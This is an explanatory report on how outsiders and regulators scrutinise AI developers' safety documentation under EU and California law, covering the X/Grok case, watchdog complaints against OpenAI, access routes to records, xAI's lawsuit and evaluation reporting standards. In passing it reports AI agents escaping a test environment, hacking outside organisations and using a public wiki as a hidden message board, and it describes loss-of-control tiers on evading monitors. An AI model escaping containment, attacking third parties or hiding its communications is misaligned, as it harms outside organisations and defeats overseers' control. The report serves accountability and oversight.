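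The case rests only partly on that report. The Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised, exposing citizens in the EU to serious harm". The images were already circulating, so the Commission would have had grounds to examine X's safeguards even if a report had arrived on time. The Commission is asking whether X produced a report; it did not announce that one was missing or late. PPC Land notes that opening proceedings does not prejudge the outcome. The case was still open in early December 2026.

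Whether X sent a report in time is still a useful question because it is much easier to answer than whether X's safeguards were adequate. The Commission needs only two dates to decide if the report was late, whereas to assess the safeguards it has to judge what a careful platform would have done. A future case might not need the paperwork, because the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent since 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security.

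Outsiders also had a clue in X's annual reports on the risks its service creates. Vergnolle found that none of the three reports mentions Grok. X could reply that Grok is a separate service that the reports did not have to cover. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the two and concluded that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. The Commission has not yet ruled on that point. Anyone who claims a document is missing first has to show that the law required it, just as someone checking a New York employer has to establish that the hiring law covers its software.

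### A promised item is missing

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so outsiders can check whether a developer has kept each definite promise in its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, published such a check of OpenAI in September 2026. The group alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times during the year, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

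The allegation rests on OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 and names as its framework under California's law. It covers four categories of severe risk:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down

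OpenAI describes risk in tiers from 1 to 3. In cyber offence, a tier 1 model may give no more help than public sources, while a tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

Between May and mid-September, OpenAI made three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project found none of the twelve tiers (four categories for each release) in the system cards.

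OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called its Preparedness Framework, an older policy with its own risk levels, the foundation of its approach, and said the newer framework explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. Under the older policy, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and the company rated Astra "Critical", the top level, for cybersecurity. But OpenAI's reply does not explain why it left out the tiers. Calling the older policy the foundation also does little to help OpenAI, because the newer framework is the one it adopted to satisfy California.

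An official who read OpenAI's framework would find the allegation less clear-cut than a count of missing tiers would make it seem. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which is weaker than promising to assign one every time. It also defined no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it says it is still learning to assess, so the number of missing tiers falls from twelve to nine.

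Other passages support the Midas Project's case. OpenAI wrote, without any such qualification, that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also wrote that it documents the results in what California calls a transparency report and publishes details in system cards or elsewhere. OpenAI would therefore have to explain why it was not practicable to rate its models on scales it had already written, or why it left the ratings out of the published results.

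The missing tiers also differ in how much they leave the public without.

| Risk category | Tiers defined in the new framework | Nearest rating under the older policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | High for GPT-5.6, Critical for GPT-6 Astra |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three | High for GPT-5.6, for biological and chemical risk |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None |
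| Loss of control | Three, partly exploratory | Below High for GPT-5.6 in AI self-improvement, which is only part of this risk |

A reader can almost work out the tier for cyber offence, because OpenAI's description of tier 2 closely matches the definition of High in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Both describe a model that removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

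Loss of control has no such equivalent. A tier 2 model in this category can reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked another company, so an investigator would particularly want to know how OpenAI had rated them on this scale. OpenAI did publish other safety results, such as its report that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when working as an agent. But results about how a model handles harmful requests do not show whether it would evade control on its own.

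The three missing loss-of-control ratings are therefore the strongest part of the complaint. Even if they had been published, though, a reader who knew that Astra was in tier 2 would not have known which safeguards applied. The framework does not attach particular safeguards to each tier. It says that OpenAI tailors its safeguards to a model's capability "as appropriate".

### A promise with disputed wording

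The Midas Project's earlier complaint, in February 2026, concerned the safeguards themselves and was much harder to establish. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it had treated as High in cybersecurity risk. The Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

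OpenAI replied that the group had misread the rule. It said the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's system card. It also said that the model had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that its internal experts agreed. But the company had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

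The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, wrote that the rule did not look ambiguous to him.

To uphold this complaint, an official would first have to decide what the rule meant. If OpenAI's reading was correct, the official would have to show that the model had an ability OpenAI could not measure definitively. Under the Midas Project's reading, the official would still need to know which safeguards OpenAI had in place at the time, which would probably require internal records.

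The September complaint needs far less fact-finding, because anyone can read the framework and search the system cards for the word "tier". OpenAI can respond by pointing to the ratings or by arguing that the promise was conditional, and an outsider can check either answer against the published text. The facts are nearly settled before the investigation begins, so the dispute is about what they imply.

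Missing items are attractive targets for an investigation, but targeting them gives developers a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told *Fortune* that companies are free to choose their own rules and then simply have to follow them. If a company had promised only to "consider" rating its models, the Midas Project would have had no missing items to count. Stelling and colleagues found that most safety frameworks already use such wording for important decisions.

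### How California's Attorney General responded

In February the Attorney General's office told *Fortune* that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation of the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. No public report of action on that complaint or the September one had appeared by early December 2026. Outsiders cannot tell whether the office rejected the allegations, is still examining them or never took them up.

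The California Attorney General's Office did investigate OpenAI over something else. Its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. The office said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law. The attack investigation led to the November lawsuit, which the state brought under its unfair competition and nuisance laws.

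The Attorney General and the European Commission both opened their cases after visible harm, so neither case shows that a gap in a published record is enough to make a regulator act. Such a gap may be enough to prompt press coverage. *Fortune* covered both of the Midas Project's complaints and got a response from OpenAI each time. In its February response, OpenAI admitted that the rule was ambiguous.

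### The record conflicts with something else

A reader can look for contradictions within a single document. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason for caution in one case but not in another. It wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level in cybersecurity, but it applied the safeguards for that level because it could not rule this out. It also lacked a definitive test for long-range autonomy, but there it relied on indirect tests and concluded that the extra safeguards were unnecessary.

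OpenAI also wrote in the card that the model could take on "long-running tasks", and that one of its features enabled "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". Given these phrases, an investigator can ask OpenAI exactly what test result would have led it to conclude that the model had long-range autonomy. The phrases do not prove that the model had such autonomy in the sense OpenAI meant, because a model might work for hours on a task that a person has set and still be unable to operate independently.

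Contradictions between a document and a company's conduct are more dramatic and easier to misjudge. After the July attack, some safety experts argued that the models involved might have crossed into a risk category that required OpenAI, under its own policy, to pause their development (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean...*). Earlier that month, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical.

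The attack casts doubt on that rating but does not show that it was wrong. Two models took part, Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released, and the system card covers only Sol. If the unreleased model did the harder work, the rating could be correct. Before alleging a contradiction, an investigator should check that the document and the conduct concern the same model in the same period, and that what happened meets the company's definition of the risk level. A sensible next step here is to ask how and when OpenAI rated the unreleased model.

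Comparing several years of reports can reveal a conflict that no single report contains. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, including some that use AI-generated images of public figures. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified this risk, and the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual risk reports. Anyone who read the four reports in order could have asked what Meta had done about the risk in the meantime.

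The finding is a stronger example than the dispute over Sol because Meta wrote all four reports about the same services and the same risk. The finding is still provisional, and Meta can inspect the Commission's file and reply. The Commission had opened the proceedings in April 2024, so the later reports helped it build an existing case.

### What investigators want from documentation

All these readers worked with whatever the companies had chosen or been obliged to write. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (2024), Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova asked 19 people outside the companies what they would rather have. The interviewees, who spoke to them between July and October 2023, had experience of AI policy and of investigating the effects of companies' AI systems. Thirteen worked for civil society organisations, and six were lawyers who practised or studied AI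 regulation.

In hour-long sessions, the participants first imagined a "magic paper" that would answer any question about an AI system. They then commented on a real document as they read it. Each chose Google's model card for face detection, Microsoft's notes on software that detects sentiment in text, or Meta's explanation of how Instagram selects posts.

They wanted to know more about how people use a system, because that is where harm occurs. One lawyer complained that the face-detection card "divorces the conversation from the uses of the model". Meta's document gave only some of the rules for selecting posts, and one researcher wanted the full list to work out which rule might harm which group. Others asked who had decided what problem the system should solve, what incentives the developers had and how much the company paid the people who labelled its data. Several wanted documentation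 of unfinished models, while there was still time to change them.

The researchers grouped the participants' complaints into four barriers. Companies put their own needs ahead of those of the people a system affects, for example by reporting accuracy when a community fears surveillance. One participant said, "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better." Companies also publish documents about their safest and most polished models, which can draw critics' attention away from the worrying ones. Policymakers rely too heavily on transparency, which is easy to agree on but does not by itself oblige anyone to fix a problem. Companies also use lists of limitations to shift responsibility for harm onto users.

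Participants also pointed to a legal reason for the gaps. If a company writes that it knows of a harmful use, someone may later cite the document against it in court, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the subject out.

The researchers did the study at Microsoft, and some people refused to take part because a technology company was funding it, so the sample may be friendlier to the industry than the field as a whole. Sixteen of the 19 participants were in the United States. The study records participants' opinions of these documents, not whether the documents had helped anyone in an actual case.

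The interviews took place before laws made documentation compulsory. Those laws have lowered one of the barriers. Under SB 53, a developer can no longer document only the released models that reflect well on it, though it can still withhold public documentation of models it uses only in-house. The participants mainly asked for information about how models are actually used and whom they affect, and that request remains largely unmet.

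### False leads and missed harms

An investigator who works from documents can spend months on a fault that hurt nobody. Before opening a case over a gap, it helps to ask what the missing item would have told the public and whether that information is available elsewhere. By that standard, the missing cyber tier for GPT-6 Astra looks minor, because OpenAI had already announced that the model was at the highest level of the company's older scale. The missing loss-of-control tier looks much more serious. A campaign group that gives all twelve gaps the same weight makes it easy for the company to answer the weakest complaints and ignore the rest.

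A regulator may want to bring an easy case over a small fault early, even if nobody was harmed, so that other firms take their own promises seriously. But a regulator that picks cases this way will tend to pursue the companies that write the most specific documents. OpenAI exposed itself to the September complaint by defining tiers. A more dangerous developer with a vaguer framework might never attract attention.

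The opposite error is to treat a clean record as reassurance. Vergnolle found that X's reports treated the protection of minors mainly as a matter of checking ages and controlling children's access to the platform. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". Someone using the reports to choose which risks to investigate would probably have chosen a different one. Nothing in the reports showed how few people worked on Grok's safety. According to internal documents that reached the press, that team had two or three members for most of 2025.

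An investigator can guard against this by also starting from the harm. Complaints, court filings and interviews with the people affected may point to a problem that developers did not have to write about or preferred to describe in other terms. A lawyer whose client appears in one of Grok's images can tell that something went wrong without X's risk reports. The reports become useful later, for showing which dangers X had considered and which it had left out.

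## Obtaining the records that are not published

Published summaries can only partly help the newspaper find out whether its articles were used to train GPT-5.6 Sol, and a lawyer whose client appears in one of Grok's images will also need more than the public documents. Both will need records from the companies' own files. Officials can demand many of these records, but outsiders mostly can't, and they usually can't read what officials have received either.

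The gap between what the public can see and what regulators can obtain is widest for the most capable models. In the EU, the law gives the public at most summaries, while the AI Office can demand the full files and access to the model. In California, developers file incident reports and internal-risk summaries in confidence, and the state's Attorney General can subpoena more, as he did from OpenAI in 2026.

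### How the AI Office obtains information

The AI Office prefers to begin informally. It uses what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers to check compliance and clear up questions, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Until August 2026 it had to rely on this cooperation because it could not yet enforce the rules. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office expects the dialogues to continue and intensify now that it has enforcement powers. The dialogues let officials ask follow-up questions quickly, but the public does not see the answers.

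If a dialogue fails, the AI Office can formally request the technical documentation that the developer has to keep, and any other information the Office needs to assess compliance, under Article 91 of the AI Act. The request sets a deadline. The Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also prompt a request when it needs information for its own work.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the documents are insufficient, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel. As *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains, the Office can appoint independent experts and require access through an API (the connection that other software uses to send prompts to a model) or by other technical means, including source code. This access shows how the model behaves now but can't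 reveal what the developer knew on the day of release, so an official who suspects a misleading safety report would also want the documents.

A developer that obstructs either step risks a fine even if its model is safe. Refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own", the lawyer Elisabetta Righini says in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. In practice, a fine for not answering may require two requests. Euractiv reports that if a developer does not answer the first, the Commission can issue a second, and the developer faces a fine if it ignores that one too. EU competition law has a similar sequence. A company may decline a "simple request" but may not answer it falsely, and if it declines, the Commission can compel an answer by formal decision.

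Under Article 93, the AI Office can order a developer to meet its obligations or reduce a risk, and in extreme cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can avoid an order about a systemic risk by offering commitments. The Commission can make these binding and then declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to settlements in competition cases. If a case ends this way, outsiders may never get a public finding about what went wrong, but a binding commitment would be easier to enforce than the loose promises in most safety frameworks.

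The AI Office has few people to do all this. About 140 people work there, 40 of them on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the team supervising general-purpose models alone should grow to at least 160 by 2030.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

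The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Each was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce severe risks.

More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with the EU's copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. So a gap in the public record can be enough to make a regulator at least ask for an explanation. That is encouraging for the newspaper, whose complaint would rest on such a gap.

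The other requests concerned safety and went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they protect a model from theft by people or by an AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked whether models run in environments they cannot escape, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

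At first the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request. In September, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the requests had gone mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. A month later, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies after their agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's account of that report, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, and the AI Office sent formal requests because it judged the documents insufficient. Virkkunen confirmed that requests had gone out but did not name the recipients. If Euronews is right, the AI Office moved from voluntary cooperation to compulsion against two of the largest developers in under eleven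 weeks.

A request for information is an early step, and the Commission had announced no formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by 5 December 2026. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission might open them in December or January. The model access reported so far also came by agreement. The EU had sought Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it, according to The Next Web, and by September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

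The two cases may also test how far the AI Office's powers reach. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped. The argument is stronger for a model the company has never released than for one that customers were already using. If the argument succeeds, the AI Office could demand documents about the released model but might have no right to documents about the tests. California's law would then be more useful here, because it requires at least a summary of the risks from internal use.

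### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

Article 77 of the AI Act lets national authorities that enforce fundamental rights, including protection from discrimination, request any documentation created or kept under the Act if they need it for their work. An equality body investigating a landlord's screening software, for example, could use this power to request records even though it has no authority over the company that trained the model. If the documents are not enough to determine whether anyone broke the law, the body can ask the national regulator for AI products to organise a technical test. Under the Commission's 2025 proposal for the AI Omnibus, document requests would also go through that regulator, which would have to obtain the documents from the company where necessary.

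Article 77 gives equality bodies a right to documents about the Act's listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. It took effect on 2 August 2026, but the documents may not exist yet, because the Omnibus delayed the rules for those uses. Companies do not have to write the main records until 2 December 2027.

Technical documentation exists for the general-purpose model inside the software. The words "any documentation" may cover it, but that reading is untested. It would be safer to ask a national AI authority to request the documentation through the AI Office, a route the Code of Practice already provides for.

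Some of these bodies already have powers over AI developers under older laws. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, data protection authorities can order a company to hand over records about its use of personal data. In April 2025, Ireland's authority opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' personal data to train Grok, as PPC Land reported. An investigator whose case involves personal data may do better to complain to a data protection authority than to wait for Article 77.

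### What California collects in confidence

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and internal-risk summaries under SB 53, but the law gives it no power like the one in Article 91. If a summary is vague, the office can ask for the test logs behind it but can't use SB 53 to compel the developer to provide them.

A public-records request won't produce either kind of document, or reports from employees who warn officials about a danger, because SB 53 exempts them all. The exemption covers only the documents themselves, so a journalist can still request the office's procedures for handling them, or its staffing and budget for the work, unless another exemption applies.

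The office's first anonymised annual report on incidents is due in 2027. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Attorney General must produce a similar annual report on what employees have disclosed. The statute does not prescribe categories, so the first incident report could contain a breakdown by type of harm or little more than a total. Because few companies develop frontier models, officials may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep readers from guessing which company an entry describes.

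Even a bare total would be useful, because readers could compare it with the incidents that companies have disclosed publicly. But a total of zero after a year of well-publicised break-ins would be hard to interpret, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that a developer could reasonably decide a break-in did not qualify. Zero could mean that there were no reportable incidents or that someone failed to report one. Wright and colleagues found the same ambiguity in New York's hiring audits.

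### What outsiders can obtain

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone who works with them to protect trade secrets, source code and the conduct of investigations. Members of the Scientific Panel sign a confidentiality declaration before they start. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The public can't read any company documents that the panel may have seen.

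Confidentiality also protects people who give the AI Office information. The European Commission has opened three secure channels: one for complaints about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, one for people who work with AI providers, and one for firms that build products on someone else's model. The newspaper's complaint doesn't fit neatly into any of them, because it is about a model's training data, and the newspaper neither works with OpenAI nor builds on its models. It could still write to the AI Office directly, but a complaint would not entitle it to see OpenAI's answer.

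Under the rules, even simple facts can stay hidden. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. A Commission spokesman would not say when the report arrived. The date matters, as Cornelißen points out, because the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about this one weeks before they confirmed it. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI met this requirement, although that depends only on when it learned of the incident and when it reported it.

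Similarly, California's SB 53 gives readers no way to appeal redactions in the documents developers publish. A reader who doubts a developer's explanation for a redaction can only raise it with the Attorney General, who can seek the full version in an investigation.

EU citizens, residents and registered organisations can ask the Commission for documents under a 2001 regulation on public access, including documents that companies have sent it. But the AI Act leaves the technical documentation with the developer until officials request it, so before then the Commission has nothing to release. It does hold the safety reports that developers must send in, but it can withhold them to protect commercial interests or an investigation unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A request for the list of documents in a file, or for the dates on which they arrived, is more likely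 to succeed than a request for the documents themselves. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer and can extend this once. Applicants can ask it to reconsider a refusal, then go to the European Ombudsman or the EU's courts.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a more generous right of access, but to different information. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to obtain internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. The data can include details of how a platform recommends content and the results of tests on new features before launch. A platform can object if disclosure would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets,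 but it must propose an alternative.

This right doesn't extend to a model developer's technical documentation as such. The right could still be valuable where a platform builds a chatbot into its service, as X did with Grok. Researchers could ask how often users generated a certain kind of image, how moderators responded and what X found when it tested the feature. Kawakami and colleagues' interviewees wanted this sort of information about use, which model documentation rarely supplies.

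Lawsuits are another way to obtain unpublished records, because each side can normally demand relevant documents from the other. Courts in cases involving OpenAI and Perplexity have labelled training data "Highly Confidential – Attorneys' Eyes Only". xAI cites those orders as proof that such data deserve protection, according to PPC Land. But under such orders, a newspaper's lawyers can still examine a competitor's most sensitive files under a judge's supervision, though they can't show them to the newsroom.

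| Route | Who can use it | Does it reach model documentation? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 91 | AI Office | Yes, including unpublished files |
| AI Act, Article 77 | National bodies protecting fundamental rights | Yes for high-risk uses, but the main records are not due until December 2027 |
| EU access-to-documents request | EU citizens, residents and registered organisations | Only files the Commission already holds, and it can withhold them |
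| Digital Services Act research access | Approved researchers | Generally no; it covers data about platforms, including AI features built into them |
| California public-records request | Anyone | No, for the incident reports and internal-risk summaries filed under SB 53 |
| Documents exchanged in a lawsuit | The parties' lawyers | Yes, if relevant, often under a confidentiality order |

### xAI's challenge to public disclosure

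Outsiders depend heavily on the documents that companies must publish, and xAI is asking the courts to reduce those as well. It sued California's Attorney General on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it published a brief description of its training data, which it said revealed no trade secrets, but it argued that full compliance would require it to disclose more, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

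xAI's case rests partly on the US Constitution's ban on governments taking private property for public use without compensation. xAI argues that its knowledge of which datasets to use is a trade secret, and that publication would destroy the secrecy on which its value depends. xAI wrote that if OpenAI learned xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it too. xAI also complains that the law changed the rules partway through its work. The company began collecting data in spring 2023, before legislators introduced the bill, but AB 2013 covers systems released since January 2022.

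California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting the state, compares the summary to an ingredient label and notes that developers don't have to hand over their datasets, algorithms or source code. xAI answers that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

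In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found xAI's claim too general. xAI had conceded that AI companies' datasets often overlap, and had not alleged that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. A company that described a particular secret, in a sealed filing if necessary, might have a stronger claim.

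The other main argument rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI says AB 2013 forces it to publish information that mainly helps competitors, since consumers care how well a chatbot works and have little use for the number of data points used to train it. It says its own model cards are a better kind of disclosure because they report how its models perform, including on tests for political bias.

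Performance tests can't replace information about training data, though. An artist can't learn from them whether a developer copied their drawings, nor can a patient learn whether it used their medical records. The tests are also less reliable when nobody outside knows the training data, because a model may have been trained on the test questions. A group of researchers made this point to the appeal court, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, argues that removing dangerous material from the training data is probably the best way to stop a model from helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon, and that outsiders who know nothing about the data can't tell whether a developer has done so.

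The outcome may depend on how strictly the courts examine the law. American courts apply roughly three tests to laws that compel speech:

- Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, California would have to show a compelling reason for the law and a close fit between the law and that reason.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, it would have to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.
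- The most lenient test, known as *Zauderer* after a 1985 Supreme Court case, allows the state to require factual, uncontroversial information about a product if the requirement is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

Judge Bernal chose the intermediate test because he found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, giving people information they can use to choose between products. Other laws that require a company to speak directly to the public generally face strict scrutiny in federal courts in the western states. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the order at length. The judge wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information, but also that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning. Evidence might yet show that such general summaries are of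 little use, or that the law requires more disclosure than necessary.

More general training data summaries under California's AB 2013 are less likely to reveal trade secrets, but they also make it harder for the state to argue that the summaries help anybody. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that an illustrator who reads a summary might learn where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

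xAI also called the law unconstitutionally vague, because it does not define "dataset" or say how high-level a summary should be. Judge Bernal was unpersuaded at this stage, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. But the law's list of 12 topics is open-ended, and when the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. It is deciding only whether to suspend the law for xAI in the meantime, and developers still have to publish their summaries.

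The appeal matters beyond training data. If the judges apply strict scrutiny in a broad ruling, xAI or another developer could use that ruling to challenge SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains. A victory for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten those laws less. SB 53 may be even more vulnerable than AB 2013 to a free speech challenge, because it makes companies publish their own assessments of severe risks, and a judgement about risk is harder to describe as a plain fact than the source of a dataset. In 2024 the same appeal court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech.

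Such a ruling would probably do less damage to the requirements for confidential filings, because Judge Bernal distinguished laws that make a company address the public from laws that make it report to the government. States that could no longer require public documents might therefore ask for more confidential ones, leaving outsiders with even less to read.

### Weighing secrecy against scrutiny

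Some records should stay confidential. A detailed account of how a model escaped its test environment could help somebody repeat the attack, and the questions used to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons might be dangerous in themselves. Companies may also report incidents more candidly when they don't expect their reports to be published. xAI's commercial concern is reasonable too, at least for recent and unusual datasets, though rivals will usually gain less from a list that is several years old.

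The main drawback of secrecy is that very few people read the records. If a handful of officials misunderstand a safety report or never read it, nobody else can notice. This seems to be a real danger, since state auditors found many potential violations of New York City's hiring law that the responsible department had missed. The AI Office has more expertise than that department did, but its 40 safety staff supervise companies that employ thousands of people.

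The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* adds an objection of principle. It quotes a legal fellow at the institute, who argues that the companies that build these systems should not also decide what the public gets to know about them. The institute supports California in the xAI case.

Test questions, security details and unusual data sources can justify secrecy, but it is hard to see what trade secret OpenAI would lose if the Commission disclosed when the wiki report arrived, or whether a developer had answered a request on time. Officials could publish a log of the documents they have requested and received, with dates, and keep the contents confidential. A journalist could then at least see that a report was late or that a request had gone unanswered for months, and ask the AI Office what it had done about it.

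## Testing a developer's claims

An investigator who obtains a document still has to check whether it is accurate, which is possible only for claims specific enough to test. For example, if a developer writes that version 2 of its model gave harmful answers to 12 of the 1,000 prompts in a public test, anyone with access to that version can run the prompts and count the harmful answers. No result could disprove a claim that the model "performs well" on safety tests.

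### Claims that can fail

Investigators can disprove a false claim if the developer defines what it measured, names the model version, describes the test and states how uncertain the result is. A developer that leaves out any of these can explain away almost any contrary finding.

An error rate needs a definition of an error and a total to divide by. In its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reports how often the model avoided disallowed answers in a set of difficult conversations that the company built around cases its existing models handled badly. It warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". A reporter who multiplied them by the number of ChatGPT conversations would get an alarming figure that doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

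The version matters because a test of GPT-5.6 Luna can't refute a claim about GPT-5.6 Sol, and a test run in November can't refute a claim about the model as it was in July if the developer has changed it since.

A description of the test should cover the questions, the instructions and tools the model received, the number of attempts it had, and who graded the answers. The uncertainty in the score depends largely on the number of questions. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly might have a true success rate from about 50% to 70%. With 600 correct answers out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 57% to 63%. A reader who doesn't know the number of questions can't tell whether a three-point improvement is real or due to chance.

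### What an outsider needs to repeat a test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turned these conditions into a reporting standard. Its 28 criteria are for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, though most would suit tests of hacking ability equally well. The table groups the criteria and adds what a reader loses if the developer ignores them.

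| What the developer should report | What a reader can't do without it |
|---|---|
| The danger the test concerns, the result that would indicate it, and an example question with an answer | Judge whether the test has much to do with the danger |
| The number and type of questions, and who or what graded the answers and how | Score a second run in the same way |
| The exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts and tools testers used to draw out the model's abilities | Set up the same model in the same way |
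| Typical scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | Tell a real difference from luck |
| Human scores, or another comparison and the reason for using it | Judge whether a score is high |
| The conclusion, what would have disproved it, how long staff had to interpret the results, and any notable disagreement | Check the developer's reasoning |

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to three system cards from spring 2025. All three had helped write STREAM, and the companies had published the cards before it existed, so low scores were likely. But the researchers chose these cards because they were among the most detailed available, and gave the companies a chance to comment on their judgements.

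Some criteria are alternatives to each other, so the comparison counts 23. OpenAI's card for o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of longer questions about biological risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

Each company would have at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria if it had copied the best practices of the other two. No company met the remaining seven. None of the companies published an example question, fully described how testers drew out the model's abilities, or stated concretely what result would have changed its conclusion.

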